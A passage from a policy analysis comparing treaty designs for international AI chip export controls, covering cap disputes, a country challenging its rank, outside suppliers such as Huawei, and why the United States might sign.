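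Under the criteria clause, the president cannot change the cap or the test, but officials could still reinterpret the test and announce that Germany fails it. Germany would get written reasons and, if the treaty provided for arbitration, a hearing. But if sales stopped during an 18-month case, Germany could win and still have missed a generation of chips. The treaty would need to require that shipments continue until the arbitrators decided.

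The joint-body clause keeps the old allocations in place if the Council cannot agree. The United States therefore cannot cut Poland's share on its own, but because computing needs grow so fast, a government could make Poland fall behind just by blocking every increase. The Council could prevent this by making allocations rise automatically, for example in line with the performance of the best chip on sale.

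None of the clauses can keep the United States in the treaty. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice, without a vote in Congress. If the chip treaty required a year's notice and made exporters honor existing licenses, Poland could probably still get its last 12,000 chips, and its companies would have time to change their plans. In May 2025 companies learned two days before the deadline that they would not have to comply with the Diffusion Rule, and learning that late that they did have to comply would have cost them much more.

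#### Poland challenges its rank

If the exporter sets the list, Poland is in the same position as in early 2025. It can ask why it ranks below Germany and lobby for a change, but the outcome depends on whether an official is sympathetic.

Under the criteria clause, Poland can see what it has to fix. If its law and inspections pass but its customs service does not record serial numbers, the government can buy scanners and apply again. The United States would probably insist on a national security exception, as it does at the WTO, and a broad exception would make the criteria nearly worthless. A compromise might let an exporter override the test for 12 months, for example in response to secret intelligence about a smuggling ring. The limit would then end unless most of the other parties agreed to extend it.

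A joint body would at least hear Poland's case, but it might not decide the case on its merits. If members vote on allocations, Poland may have to trade its support on farm subsidies for another 10,000 chips. If the body followed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's design, Poland would need approval from both Washington and Beijing, whereas in 2025 it had to convince only Washington.

#### A supplier outside the treaty

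Suppose Poland has used its whole allocation, and Huawei, whose government has not signed the treaty, offers it the equivalent of 30,000 H100s, or 474 million TPP. Under the exporter's-list clause, Poland can accept. Its total would rise to 1,264 million TPP, 60 percent above the cap, without anyone breaking the treaty, because the cap applies only to sales by the exporting parties.

The same thing could happen under the criteria clause unless Annex A also covered chips from outsiders. The parties could require a country to register all its advanced chips and protect them equally well, whoever made them. Poland could still buy from Huawei, but if it hid those chips it would no longer meet the criteria and could lose its unlimited access to Nvidia's. This would deter Poland only as long as it valued that access more than secrecy.

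The joint-body clause is the only one of the three that makes the purchase a breach, because Poland itself promised to stay below a total. This duty is much heavier than any BIS put on a middle-tier government, and Poland would reasonably want something in return, such as a guaranteed share of supply or equivalent limits on Germany and the United States. Huawei would have no obligations and could sell to countries that never signed.

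So a treaty that limits totals needs all the large suppliers to join, or importers willing to refuse those that don't. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal makes China a founding member partly for this reason. O'Keefe starts with a club of democracies and leaves open whether it should admit other countries. He notes that China is trying to build its own chip industry. His approach would be easier to start but would depend more on Huawei remaining short of chips.

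### Why a dominant exporter would sign

The most serious difficulty is that the United States already gets much of what it wants without a treaty. It can set conditions, change them when a new president takes office, and exempt a country that offers investment. Malaysia and Singapore promised to cooperate in 2026 even though the United States had guaranteed them nothing. A treaty would add arbitrators who could overrule BIS, a duty to license sales that officials dislike, and perhaps foreign inspectors in American data centers. The Senate would have to approve a formal treaty by a two-thirds majority. The main exporters of nuclear technology reached a similar conclusion and coordinate their sales through guidelines that are not legally binding.

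The best reply is that selling chips gives Washington no lasting leverage over other suppliers or over buyers who have found an alternative. The United States depends on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories, and the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could demand a say in return for continuing to cooperate. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to use these strengths when they negotiate. An American promise to consult the Netherlands before changing a cap would somewhat limit Washington's freedom, but it might secure Dutch export controls that the United States cannot reliably impose by itself.

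A binding promise can also be worth money. In the model of when buyers accept conditions, suppose an order of chips is worth $500 million to an operator if supply is certain to continue, and nothing if Washington cuts it off. If the operator sees a 20 percent risk of a cutoff, the order is worth $400 million, and a treaty that reduces the risk to 5 percent raises that to $475 million. The United States could then ask for security duties that cost the operator up to $75 million more before it preferred its alternative.

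A condition of sale loses its force once the buyer no longer needs the exporter's chips, but a buyer that accepts inspections by treaty in 2027 still owes them in 2032, when Huawei may have good chips to sell. Ansari warns that the period in which a few companies control chipmaking may be about as long as the time needed to develop and deploy the verification hardware. If the United States waits until it has lost its lead, it will have less to offer in return for inspections.

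This argument is a good one if a government expects its lead to shrink. In late 2026 Huawei still could not meet demand at home, so American officials could reasonably believe they had several years before they needed to give anything up. They may also doubt that an importer would keep its promises once it had an alternative to American chips, since it could withdraw as easily as the United States could. Requiring inspections to continue after withdrawal would help in principle, but someone would still have to make the importer admit the inspectors.

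The United States would have less reason to refuse a smaller agreement. It could promise six months' notice before lowering a country's cap, written reasons for the change, and delivery of anything it had already licensed, with an exception for emergencies. Importers could promise to keep a register of their chips and to answer questions about missing ones within 30 days. Neither side would need new hardware or a joint body. Poland would still have no guarantee of being in the same tier as Germany, but it would know why its tier was lower and would have six months to contest a cut to its cap before the cut took effect.
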